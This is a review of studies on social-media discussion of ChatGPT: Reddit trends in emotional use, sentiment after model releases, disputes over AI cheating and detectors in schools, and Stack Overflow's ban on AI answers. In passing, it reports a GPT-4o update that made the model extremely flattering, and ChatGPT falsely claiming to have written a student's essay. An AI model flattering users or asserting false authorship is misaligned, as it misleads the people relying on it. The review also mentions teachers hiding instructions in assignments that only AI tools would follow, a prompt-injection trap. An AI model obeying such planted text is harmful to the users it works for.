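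Complaints grew less than their share of help requests suggests, because help requests themselves fell from 3.7% to 2.8% of all posts. "Not working" posts rose only from about 0.6% to 0.9% of all posts, while "how to" questions fell from about 2.3% to 0.7%, so most of the shift came from the decline in beginners' questions. The share of help requests that fitted none of the subtypes also grew, from 22% to 37%.

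These figures measure what people posted about ChatGPT, not how they used it. The share of posts about programming fell by two thirds, which does not mean that programmers stopped using it. Dai and colleagues argue that people post what seems worth posting, usually something new or something they feel strongly about. A working program from a chatbot was new in January 2023, but by 2025 using chatbots to write programs was part of many people's jobs, and they had no reason to post about it. The paper's explanation draws on domestication theory, which comes from research on how households absorb new technology.

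Some discussion also moved elsewhere, as programmers and other specialists set up their own subreddits. Either explanation fits a technology that people now take for granted, but the posts cannot show how much each contributed. The users also changed over the three years. Most of the 89,346 users posted only once, and about half of each day's posts were by people who had not posted there before. The people who asked how to use ChatGPT in 2023 were therefore mostly not the ones who complained about it in 2025.

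### Therapy and attachment

While posts about most uses declined, those about emotional uses grew. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment to a chatbot or companionship with one rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends bend upwards at the release of GPT-4o, in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy and 63 for attachment. Posts on AI sentience also increased, and their trend bends at the release of a new voice mode in July 2024.

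Dai and colleagues found little overlap between posts about therapy and posts about attachment. They counted 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 were about both. That is still more than seven times the roughly 48 posts that would be about both by chance if the two subjects were unrelated.

Among posts about therapy alone, 20% told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 4.9% of those about attachment alone. The therapy posts typically used words such as "trauma", "anxiety" and "advice", while the attachment posts more often contained "personality", "conversation" and "friend". People who posted about attachment were about nine times as likely to have given the chatbot a name. They were also more likely to complain that its quality had recently declined (6.6% against 1.0%). A slight change in the model may matter less to someone who wants advice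 than to someone attached to the chatbot's particular manner.

Emotional use also changed the ways people said ChatGPT had improved their lives. The share of posts about its positive impact that concerned mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%.

These posts do not show that emotional use was common. Dai and colleagues cite a September 2025 analysis by OpenAI's economics team that found 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. People feel strongly about such conversations, so they have more reason to post about them. Part of the increase could also come from people becoming more willing to admit to having them. But because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, a small share of messages can still involve many people.

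### An alert in October 2024

Dai and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have spotted the emotional trend while it was happening. They designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, that reads posts as they arrive and raises an alert when a feature becomes more common. It works like a series of bets. For each feature, the program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets every day that the feature has increased. It multiplies its money by

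1 + λ × (*x* − *m*)

where *x* is the share of the day's posts with the feature, *m* is 1.05 times the earlier share, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the feature has not increased, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 units is at most 1 in 10. An alert at 10 units therefore carries at most a 10% risk of a false alarm, however long the program runs.

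Watching more features requires a higher threshold for each, for instance 30 units for three features. If *m* is 5% and *x* is 8% every day, the largest allowed bet multiplies the money by 1.03 a day, so reaching 30 units takes about 115 days. The method is slow because it has to distinguish a lasting change from a busy week.

The team replayed the posts in order, starting the test at the release of GPT-4o and monitoring three features. The feature for emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant raised an alert on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering. That episode brought the model's behaviour to wide public attention. OpenAI already knew of the risk, since its August 2024 report on GPT-4o had a short section on emotional reliance. The alert could have added evidence that users were discussing the subject more.

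The researchers chose the therapy feature by hand, in hindsight, whereas someone in 2024 would have had to pick it out from 64 features. Watching all 64 requires a stricter threshold, but the alert would still have come on 16 December. The quality of the features mattered more. A set that the autoencoder learned from the first 16 weeks of posts included a feature about ChatGPT as a therapist, but that feature never raised an alert, probably because it described later posts on the subject too poorly. Another feature, gratitude towards ChatGPT, would have raised an alert at about the same time as the therapy feature, though few people would have found it concerning.

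### Measuring the reaction to a release

The Delft researchers collected 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025, about two thirds of them from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. They labelled sentiment only in posts that had body text and mentioned a single AI system. Of these, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* defines sentiment as the writer's stance towards the AI system. The team used an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, to label each post and instructed it to choose "neutral" unless the writer explicitly praised or criticised the system or reported a good or bad experience with it. Questions, jokes and announcements were neutral by default. In a test on 150 posts, the model labelled 51 negative and 34 positive, while the majority of three human labellers chose negative for 42 and positive for 26. The model overcounted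 both, so its ratio of negative to positive posts was about right.

From late 2022 to late 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's systems rose from 27% to 46%, while the share of neutral posts fell from 45% to 33%. The remaining posts, about 28% in late 2022 and 21% in late 2025, were positive. But the long-run trend in positive posts is almost flat, so much of that drop may have come soon after ChatGPT's launch. Posts about Google's systems also became more negative, though more slowly.

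By contrast, posts about Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, became more positive. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of positive posts rose from 20% to 35% and the share of negative posts fell from 49% to 27%. Most of these posts came from r/ClaudeAI. The share of negative posts was higher in the Claude subreddits (37%) than elsewhere (29%), although such forums might be expected to attract fans.

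To measure the reaction to a new model, the researchers compared the share of posts about its maker that were negative in equal periods before and after the release. The periods ranged from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 days for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, depending on how often each company releases models. Sentiment changed by a statistically significant amount after 17 of the 35 releases they examined, while chance alone would produce about two such changes.

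The most favourable change came with Claude 4, when positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5. Anthropic made its programming tool Claude Code generally available at the same time, and much of the praise was for that tool. After the next version, Claude 4.1, negative posts rose by 6.4 points. In the weeks around that release, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits and acknowledged a bug that had made the model perform worse. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a release from the effects of other events around the same time, including separate decisions such as the usage limits.

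The team also studied what the posts were about, using a language model to derive 236 recurring concepts, such as "Pricing & Limits", and decide which applied to each post. After the release of GPT-4o, posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any concept. OpenAI had demonstrated live voice conversation and video, but users could not find them in the product. The balance of positive and negative posts hardly changed. In the first weeks, then, people were mainly asking where the new features were. The growth in posts about therapy and attachment only becomes clear over many months.

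To save computing time, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only for concepts that the software had found in that post's batch. A concept that seems to first appear after a release may therefore have been discussed before it but missing from the earlier batches' lists.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3

Sentiment worsened more after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 than after any other release with enough posts to judge. The share of positive posts about DeepSeek fell by 8.1 points, and the share of negative ones rose by 16.0. Many people got error messages when they tried to use the chatbot. Others objected that it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects or deleted its answers. But users also admired the engineering and the low price, and developers discussed how to run the model on their own computers.

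The 16-point change seems to reflect a change in who was posting, and doesn't show that people who had liked DeepSeek turned against it. The 119 suitable posts from the 25 days before the release presumably came from a small group of enthusiasts, and the 2,253 from the 25 days after mostly from people who had just heard of the company. This effect looks much stronger than any similar one on Twitter in early 2023. A share based on 119 posts also has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the true change could be considerably smaller or larger than 16 points.

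xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, divided opinion. Posts about xAI's models increased from 331 to 1,839, with positive ones up by 4.2 points and negative ones by 8.0. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* presents this as a uniquely divided reception. The rise in negative posts is statistically significant, but the rise in positive ones is small enough to be chance.

Much of the discussion was about Musk. He had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and users tested Grok-3 against that promise, complained of censorship and debated its hidden instructions. Many also described Grok as if it were a person with moods and political loyalties. The period after the release lasted more than four months and included posts about Musk's quarrel with President Trump, so the figures reflect opinions about Musk as well as the model.

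### Why Reddit looks more hostile than early Twitter

Early Twitter studies found more praise than criticism, but the Delft study found almost twice as many negative posts as positive ones. Part of the difference comes from the labelling method, because earlier studies of Reddit also found favourable sentiment. *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used two word-list sentiment tools on 23,773 posts and comments from before mid-August 2023, and rated 61.6% positive and 20.8% negative. *Public Opinions on ChatGPT* (Naing and Udomwong, 2024) used VADER on 164,900 comments from r/ChatGPT's first year and also found mostly positive sentiment.

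Word lists are a poor guide to this discussion. The most frequent word in the texts that Xu and colleagues classed as positive was "bot", and one of their topics had the top words "bot", "please", "prompt", "link" and "open". These words probably come from the automatic messages that moderators' software adds under posts, which tend to score as positive because they are polite.

Other software errs in the opposite direction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health*, collected 18,315 posts from r/ChatGPT that contained words such as "therapist". Positive posts outnumbered negative ones until March 2023. From April, negative posts were more common, reaching almost 50% in August. The classifier was trained on product reviews and measured tone, so it may well have labelled a post as negative if the writer described months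 of depression and then thanked ChatGPT for its help.

A fairer comparison uses studies in which a language model judged stance. For Twitter, that means the work of Rauchfleisch and colleagues on the first two months:

| Study | Posts | Method | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Twitter, first two months | Language model | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit, up to August 2023 | Word lists | 62% | 18% | 21% |
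| *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* | Reddit, on OpenAI, late 2022 | Language model | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* | Reddit, on OpenAI, late 2025 | Language model | 21% | 33% | 46% |

On Twitter, favourable posts led by 13 points. On Reddit, favourable and negative posts were almost level in late 2022, but negative posts led by 25 points three years later. If the two models applied similar standards, about a third of the 38-point gap between the Twitter and later Reddit results already existed at the launch, and the rest developed afterwards. This division is rough because the models had different instructions, but it suggests that the date matters more than the platform.

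The platform still matters. Twitter had many self-promoters, while r/ChatGPT serves partly as a help desk. According to Dai and colleagues, the subreddit also changed its rules in mid-2024, which probably reduced posts showing off users' own projects. People who have just built something with ChatGPT are usually pleased with it, and these posts fell from 4.2% to 1.7% of the total.

The later decline has some obvious causes, including the angry reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025. But the mood of the posts could also have worsened without users becoming less satisfied, because people post only what seems worth posting. Suppose that in both 2022 and 2025, 90% of users are satisfied and 2 in 100 dissatisfied users post about ChatGPT. If 1 in 100 satisfied users also posts in 2022, when ChatGPT is new, 82% of the posts are positive. If only 1 in 1,000 satisfied users posts in 2025, the positive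 share drops to 31%.

The numbers are invented, but several findings fit this account. The share of r/ChatGPT posts about error messages more than doubled, and outages dominated the early discussion of DeepSeek-R1. Praise for Anthropic grew when Claude Code gave programmers something new to talk about. To learn how much of the decline comes from this habit, researchers would need to survey users who never post.

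## The argument over cheating in schools and universities

Posts about education became much rarer in r/ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, but teachers and students kept arguing in their own forums about what to do with work that a student might not have written. The argument started with alarm that a chatbot could write essays. By 2024, much of it was about the routine work of accusing students, hearing their appeals and redesigning exams.

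### Alarm on Twitter

Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in education*, collected 247,484 English tweets from December 2022 to March 2023 that contained "ChatGPT" and one of 14 words such as "school", "exam" or "homework". A version of Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 28% of them positive, 52% neutral and 20% negative. To find out what worried people, the researchers took the 16,011 negative tweets that were not retweets, had software sort them into 200 clusters, and grouped the clusters by hand. Five concerns came up most often:

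- cheating and plagiarism
- damage to learning, especially to writing, coding and critical thinking
- the limits of ChatGPT, which gave wrong answers and cited academic papers that did not exist
- policy and social questions, such as school bans, or a university's use of ChatGPT to write an email about a mass shooting
- work, including the fear that a degree would lose its value

The search terms probably inflated two of these by picking up tweets that aren't about education. One of the 14 terms was "class", and a sample tweet in the work category predicts that ChatGPT will kill "middle class jobs". Another was "learning", and a sample tweet about ChatGPT's limits calls it a poor machine learning engineer.

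The negative label also covers several attitudes. The classifier gave it to a plain headline about professors catching students who had cheated, presumably because of the words "caught" and "cheating". One user was annoyed that ChatGPT was at capacity when they needed help with homework. Another criticized the curriculum, saying that if ChatGPT could solve it, it was not teaching critical thinking.

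Decisions by authorities changed what people tweeted about. When New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in early January 2023 (the city lifted the ban that May), tweets about policy increased, and many people discussed whether it belonged in classrooms or exams. Later in January, news that ChatGPT had passed business and law exams turned attention to jobs and the value of a degree. The largest peak of negative tweets came at the end of March, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter, largely unrelated to schools, calling for a pause on large AI experiments.

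Li and colleagues also looked at whose negative tweets spread furthest. Of the 30 accounts retweeted by the most people, 15 belonged to individual educators, 9 to individuals in technology, one to an organisation and one to a politician. The educator at the top of the list was retweeted by 9,042 people, and those retweets made up about 18% of all the negative tweets in the dataset. Trends based on all negative tweets, including retweets, therefore depend heavily on a few popular accounts. The researchers had no separate category for students, so students are hard to identify in these results.

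### What students saw on TikTok

TikTok has a younger audience. In *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes*, Haensch, Herklotz and colleagues (2023) watched the 100 most-liked English videos with the hashtag #chatgpt on 7 February 2023. Together these had almost 250 million views. They classed 53 as promotional, meaning that the videos showed ChatGPT in a good light, and 12 as critical. The rest were mostly comedy and predictions about the future of society.

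Only one of the 100 videos was about ChatGPT giving wrong answers, although this was one of the most common complaints on Twitter. Half of the critical videos warned that detection software could catch students who used ChatGPT. Viewers of these videos would have heard more about the risk of getting caught than of handing in something false. But only 40 of the videos concerned schoolwork or study, and selecting the most-liked videos favours impressive demonstrations over warnings.

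Some of the enthusiasm on TikTok was advertising. Literat, De Saint Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *It's not about laziness, it's about efficiency*, studied 980 American videos tagged with "AI" and "college" from July 2023 to June 2024. They judged 484 (49%) to be advertisements, hardly any of which carried the label that TikTok requires. The people in them usually presented themselves as students. The advertisements promised speed, better grades and, above all, work that teachers would not recognise as AI-generated, but 86 of them promoted an app for making fake nude pictures of women rather than a study tool.

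Only 180 videos were ordinary posts about AI and education, but they attracted more than half of all the comments. Commenters disagreed about what counted as cheating and what college was for. One called it lazy to rely on AI, and another replied that there was no point spending hours on something AI could do in minutes. A third asked whether the point of education wasn't to learn, and was told that editing a machine's draft was also learning. Under another video, someone wrote that students were not paying for an education but for "a piece of paper". Others said AI helped students who had jobs or dyslexia, or who could not afford a tutor.

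Most of the students in these videos liked AI. One praised ChatGPT for breaking down concepts until she understood them, which she said most professors could not do. Surveys and studies of students "using AI" count her with someone who submits a generated essay.

### From detection to enforcement on Reddit

The largest study of the dispute, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026), searched 26 education subreddits for the word "AI" and the names of AI products and related software, and found 270,929 posts and comments from November 2022 to April 2026. A language model then removed accidental matches, such as those from r/LawSchool, where "LLM" often means a Master of Laws degree.

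The researchers ran LDA with 18 topics, dropped one that made no sense, and sorted the other 17 into five groups. About 251,000 posts and comments remained:

| Group of themes | Share |
|---|---|
| Academic integrity | 37.1% |
| Teaching and learning | 28.0% |
| Careers and the future | 15.7% |
| Policy and general debate about AI | 13.2% |
| Choice of tools, job applications and medical education | 6.0% |

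The academic integrity group has four themes: enforcing the rules, AI detection and false accusations, personal stories of misconduct cases, and recognizing or disguising AI writing. The themes overlap so much that human checkers often disagreed about which one a post belonged to, which makes the 37% total more reliable than the figures for each theme. The total also reflects the researchers' choice of forums, since r/Professors and r/Teachers alone supplied 39% of the material.

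To divide the discussion into periods, the team looked for the dates at which the mix of themes changed most. For any proposed division, the simplest version of the method calculates

cost = Σ (over periods) Σ (over months *t* in the period) ‖*p*ₜ − *p̄*‖²

where *p*ₜ is the list of the 17 themes' shares in month *t* and *p̄* is the average list for that period. The best division has the lowest cost, because the months within each period resemble each other. Three of the four versions they tried put the breaks in the same places, at the start of September 2023 and of July 2024.

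Until August 2023, detection was the most prominent subject, averaging 14.1% of the discussion. In the next period, posts about enforcement rose from 8.8% to 12.5%, as teachers asked each other what counted as evidence, what penalty to give and how to handle an appeal. From July 2024, in what the researchers call a practical turn, detection fell to about 10%, while people wrote more about using AI for everyday tasks and about redesigning assessments. But enforcement reached its highest share, 15.1%, at the end of 2024, so teachers were still dealing with misconduct cases while they learned to use the tools.

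Yüce and colleagues report that detection peaked at 21.6% in November 2022 and connect this with ChatGPT's launch, but most of the posts in that peak were probably about ordinary plagiarism checks. ChatGPT appeared on the last day of that month, and the search terms included the writing assistant Grammarly and Turnitin, a company whose software had checked student work for plagiarism long before.

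The main concerns differed between forums. In r/Professors, enforcement was the largest theme, at 22%. School teachers in r/Teachers wrote more about pupils losing basic skills. Detection was the main theme in student forums such as r/College and r/UniUK, a forum for British universities, where people discussed it so much that a post asking them to stop became popular. In r/nursing and r/medicalschool, the main theme was whether AI would threaten members' careers.

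By this time some institutions had also moved from banning AI to protecting its use. One user reported a rule that "instructors may not prohibit AI use", and many teachers reacted angrily.

### Anger and replies

Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 64% of the posts and comments negative and 29% positive. Among the 17 themes, the more negative ones generally got more replies. The correlation between the themes' rankings by positivity and by number of replies was −0.72, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Posts about enforcement averaged 35.5 comments, while posts comparing AI tools averaged 4.7 and posts about choosing a degree averaged 4.4. The theme of AI replacing whole professions was an exception, as it was negative but averaged only 8 comments per post. The researchers suggest that people respond more to a personal accusation than to a distant threat to society.

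Part of this pattern may come from differences between the forums. Many posts about degrees came from r/gradadmissions, where applicants post far more than they comment, whatever the subject. Teachers' forums have long discussions about almost everything. A fairer test would compare angry and cheerful posts within the same forum.

To find out where teachers and students met, the team had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, classify 109,581 authors using up to five posts or comments by each, without usernames or subreddit names. The model labelled 35,466 authors as faculty, a category that included school teachers, 46,907 as students, and 1,910 as both, for instance graduate students who taught. It found too little evidence to label the remaining 25,298. The labels are rough, since two people who labelled a sample of 200 authors agreed with the model on only 57% and 63% of them.

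By these labels, 17.4% of the 67,682 threads had at least one teacher and one student. Detection and enforcement were the main subjects of 32% of these mixed threads, compared with 23% of all posts and comments. Students started 68% of the mixed threads whose starter the researchers could identify, and 79% of those about detection. Teachers wrote most of the replies between the two groups. Typically a student posted and several teachers each answered once.

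Yüce and colleagues describe this as conflict between accuser and accused. But the lecturers who answer a stranger on Reddit will rarely be the ones who made the accusation, and many may just be giving advice. The negative tone doesn't prove there is conflict either, because a student describing a misconduct hearing will sound unhappy even in a friendly conversation.

The paper also reports that mixed threads were two to three times as long as others, with a median of six posts and comments. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. If 70% of the people in a forum are teachers and 30% are students, a thread with two random participants includes both groups 42% of the time, and a thread with six does so 88% of the time. Errors in the labels have a similar effect, because a long thread among teachers is more likely to include a mislabelled author, and one is enough for the thread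 to count as mixed.

### What teachers object to

For *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), Mohammadi, Keramati and Rismanchian read a sample of 2,000 posts and comments from r/Professors to find out why university teachers resist AI cheating. They found three kinds of reasons besides official rules.

The first reason was learning. One professor's students used ChatGPT to get past the "difficult" parts of writing, such as choosing a topic or connecting ideas. The professor thought these were the parts they most needed to practise, and doing only the easy parts taught them nothing. The second reason was teachers' own well-being. One teacher was tired of wondering whether a human had written the work they were grading, and switched to handwritten essays. Another was sad that students had become suspicious and no longer answered when asked how they were. The third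 reason was fairness, though considerations of fairness could conflict. One professor supported inclusive teaching but saw widespread cheating and little interest from institutions in dealing with it.

In response, some teachers redesigned assignments, giving marks for notes and drafts or asking students to explain their essays in person. Others watched students more closely, using exam-monitoring software or treating a detector's result as a first warning. One professor discussed the ethics of AI by having ChatGPT write a love letter and asking students whether they would want to receive it from a partner. The paper gives no counts of these reasons and methods, so it doesn't show which were common. It also reports 2.01 million relevant posts and comments in r/Professors, which is probably a mistake, as Yüce and colleagues counted only about 1.45 million on all subjects up to April 2026.

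Teachers have a recurring problem with proof, since they may be sure that a student did not write an essay but have no evidence that would convince an appeals panel. The most upvoted post in the study by Yüce and colleagues, with 22,888 votes, came from a teacher who recommended hiding instructions in an assignment that only an AI tool would follow. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes another teacher, who did not try to prove that AI had written an essay: "I just have to prove the student didn't write it." Drafts and samples of writing done in class can help teachers show this.

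To compare high school teachers and students, Gaba and De Cristofaro collected 3,789 posts and comments from five subreddits, mostly written in 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-4 label what each one discussed. They counted anyone writing in r/teachers as a teacher and anyone writing in r/teenagers or r/highschool as a student. In the samples they checked, the writer's role was clear in 94% of the teachers' posts and 88% of the students' posts.

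| Posts that discuss | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI detectors | 31.9% | 20.4% |
| Cheating or academic integrity | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| AI harming learning | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| AI helping learning | 12.8% | 32.2% |

Teachers wrote more than students about both how chatbots harm learning and how they help it. About half of the students' posts mentioned neither and dealt with grades, accusations and rules. The two groups wrote about cheating almost equally often, but students wrote more about the software that might flag their work as cheating.

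The student figures come from 204 posts, so the 31.9% has a margin of error of about six points. The search terms included "AI detector" and "Turnitin AI", which raises the share of posts about detectors in both groups. The 31.9% therefore doesn't show what share of teenagers' comments about AI concern detectors.

### False accusations

In *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025), DeVito, Vallala and colleagues collected 1,199 Reddit posts about AI in education, most of them from 2024, and read those on academic integrity by hand. Students who said they had been falsely accused of using AI wrote 108 posts, and teachers who believed they had found cheating wrote 118. The accused students' posts averaged 45 comments each, compared with 12 for the teachers' posts, and included four of the five most upvoted posts in the collection.

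Some of these accusations come from misunderstandings of the technology. The teacher of one student quoted by Gaba and De Cristofaro asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT answered yes, and the student had to explain to several teachers and school board members why this proved nothing. ChatGPT cannot look up what it has written for other people, and it may produce a plausible "yes" for an essay it did not write. In another case, a student who asked "How can I prove my innocence?" had shown a teacher the saved versions of an essay, but the teacher still did not believe it was the student's own work.

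Many accusations involve an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. One common clue is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i* based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Text from a language model tends to score low because the model chooses likely words. People who write plainly or conventionally can also score low, including many who are writing in a second language. Gaba and De Cristofaro cite a test in which detectors flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but less than 10% of those by native speakers. They also cite a test of 14 detectors in which the share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged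 from 5% to over 30%.

Even at the low end of that range, teachers and students can both have good reason to complain. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it flags 160 essays correctly and 40 wrongly. A teacher who trusts its flags is right four times out of five, but 40 honest students have to defend themselves. If AI wrote only 50 of the essays, the same detector flags 40 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so most of the flagged students are innocent. A detector's result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common cheating is.

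Detectors also worry students who have not been accused of cheating. One feared getting bad grades throughout the coming year because of false results. Gaba and De Cristofaro found negative emotion in 77% of posts that mentioned detectors and 63% of those that did not. The gap was 19 points among students and 10 among teachers. They conclude that the use of detectors causes emotional harm. That is plausible, but posts about detectors are often about accusations, and a student accused on a teacher's instinct alone might be just as upset. Many teachers dislike the software too, including one who compared it to dowsing rods.

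The researchers in these studies could not check whether the students were telling the truth. DeVito and colleagues call the students who wrote the 108 posts innocent and treat their stories as evidence that detectors fail, but some of these students may have cheated. At least 57% of the posts named none of the three detectors the researchers searched for, so it is unclear what part the software played in many of these cases. The independent tests are better evidence that detectors make mistakes, while the posts show what happens to students who cannot prove that a detector was wrong.

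### How common cheating is

Besides the 108 false accusations, DeVito and colleagues found 33 posts by students who had cheated with AI and been caught, and 46 about cheating that nobody had caught. These counts can't establish what share of accused students were innocent, because a student with a grievance has much more reason to post than one who is guilty. If both groups were equally likely to post, 77% of accused students would be innocent. If falsely accused students were 20 times as likely to post, the figure would be only about 14%.

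Trends have the same weakness. Enforcement may have taken up more of the discussion in late 2023 because students were cheating more, because teachers had got better at noticing it, or because universities had introduced new procedures to discuss. Posts do show that cheating with AI happens, since some students admit to it. One wrote in r/teenagers that ChatGPT had written their last three essays and no teacher had suspected anything.

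Surveys include students who never post on social media. Yüce and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 92% of UK students said they used AI, up from 66% a year earlier. This figure includes students who ask for an explanation of a difficult concept as well as those who hand in a generated essay, so the share who cheat could be far lower, and it depends on what each course allows.

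A survey to estimate that share would have to ask about particular acts, such as submitting generated paragraphs when the course forbids it, and some students would still deny doing them. Haensch and colleagues chose to study TikTok partly because they expected students to distance themselves from ChatGPT if a researcher asked them about it.

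## Programmers and the Stack Overflow ban

Programmers had to deal with generated answers before most teachers did. Stack Overflow, their best-known public reference work, is a website where people ask programming questions, others answer, and readers vote the best answers to the top. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to 3D printing. Users earn reputation points for good posts, and those with enough points may edit, close and delete other people's posts. Elected volunteer moderators handle the harder cases.

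### The ban of December 2022

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow's moderators announced a "temporary policy" that banned users from posting answers generated by ChatGPT. People had always posted wrong answers, but the moderators objected to ChatGPT's because they were often wrong, looked as though they might be right, and took almost no effort to produce. If a user can generate an answer in one minute and an expert needs ten minutes to check it, an hour of careless posting creates ten hours of work for volunteers.

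*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how many newcomers pasted in ChatGPT's answers with little checking to earn points quickly on the site. Long-standing contributors called this spam.

Other technical communities made similar rules. The makers of Home Assistant, free software for controlling household devices, banned AI answers from their forums in January 2023. Their announcement, *Want to help others?* (2023), argued that only someone with the right expertise could spot subtle mistakes in these answers, and that such a person would not need AI to write them. The Stack Exchange network had no single rule, and each site debated the question for itself, according to a participant in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on a forum for the Python programming language.

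### The 2023 strike

Wu and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from 14 interviews and 2,070 messages on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing its own policies. On 29 May 2023, the network's operator privately told moderators to stop suspending users they suspected of posting AI text. The policy it published the next day conflicted with these private instructions. On 5 June, moderators and other contributors went on strike. They stopped reviewing posts, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. DevClass reported that month that volunteers had also switched off SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network.

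The company, like students accused of cheating, argued that AI detectors were unreliable. Its vice president of community, Philippe Beaudette, told IT Brew that they had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). He said that suspensions of users with few or no earlier posts had risen sharply, and that people had lost access over original work. By the company's count, only 22% of moderators were on strike. A moderator replied that these 127 people included most of the network's most active teams.

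The evidence about detectors was weaker than it sounds, because moderators said they relied mainly on their own rules of thumb. The rise in suspensions of new users is also ambiguous. If many of the people pasting in ChatGPT's answers were newcomers seeking points, accurate moderation would also have suspended mostly newcomers. To settle the matter, someone would have had to establish whether a person or a chatbot wrote each of a sample of the suspended users' posts, which is hard to do from the text alone.

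The dispute was only partly about AI, and the strikers denied any "general hatred towards AI". In 2019 the company had dismissed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. In 2023 it also stopped publishing its regular free copy of the network's posts. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, there would probably have been no strike. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the strike as a power struggle between the company and its community.

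The two sides reached an agreement at the start of August 2023. Stack Exchange then withdrew the policy in a post on Meta, in which Beaudette called it "obviously flawed" and apologised to moderators. Under the interim rule that replaced it, moderators could act if a post had one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones. The moderators voted to keep the list of signs secret, because a public list would help people evade detection. One user thought some of the signs could safely be released, since everyone already recognised an answer beginning "As a large-language model, I..." as AI-written.

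### The rule today

Stack Overflow has kept its ban and removed the word "temporary" from the title of the announcement. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarises the reasons given on the site's help page: readers expect human authors, AI cannot reliably cite its sources, and anyone who wants an answer from a chatbot can easily get one elsewhere. The last reason would still apply if the chatbot were always right.

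Other sites in the network can set different rules on AI. Stack Exchange introduced an optional banner that reminds people of their site's rule when they start to write an answer, and one version says only that they must cite AI tools (Stack Exchange, 2024). The company also tested AI-written answers on three of its smaller sites, where an experienced user had to approve each one before it appeared.

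More recently, Stack Overflow has built a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate place where AI programs can share solutions and check one another's, according to a company statement that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces. The company still bans AI answers on the site that people read.

### Speed, errors and jobs

Tweets about programming from ChatGPT's first week were mostly enthusiastic. In programming forums, the speed that people admired in ChatGPT also made programmers worry about their jobs.

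*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) examined Reddit discussions and interviews with software professionals. The researchers searched Reddit for phrases such as "ai write code" and "ai debugging code", then tallied uses and concerns in two columns. Job loss was the most frequent concern in both, with 9 and 33 entries. Poor code had 2 and 16, and the belief that AI would make programming easier had 8 and 6. Only 1 and 3 entries were about AI making people overconfident, so worries about skill were much rarer than worries about work. The numbers are small, but none of those search phrases is about jobs, so people seem to have raised the subject themselves.

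GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, offers evidence closer to actual use. Developers there attach a short message to each change and discuss bugs and proposed changes in public. In *Unveiling ChatGPT's Usage in Open Source Projects*, Tufano, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2024) searched these texts for wording that suggested someone had used ChatGPT. They read all 1,501 examples they found and judged that a developer had actually used it for the task in only 467, which they sorted into 45 kinds of task.

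More than two thirds of the matches were therefore false alarms, even though the search was designed to find uses of ChatGPT, not just mentions of its name. A later study, *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), inspected 1,161 messages that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, and also recorded whether the tool had helped. Both studies depend on developers choosing to mention the tool, so someone who used ChatGPT to fix a bug and wrote only "fixed bug" would not appear in either.

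### When agents began to write the code

In 2023, a programmer typically copied code from a chat window or accepted a few suggested lines in an editor. A coding agent does more on its own, reading a project's files, changing them, running the tests and trying again if they fail. These agents became common in 2025 and 2026, after AI tools in general had spread through the profession. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

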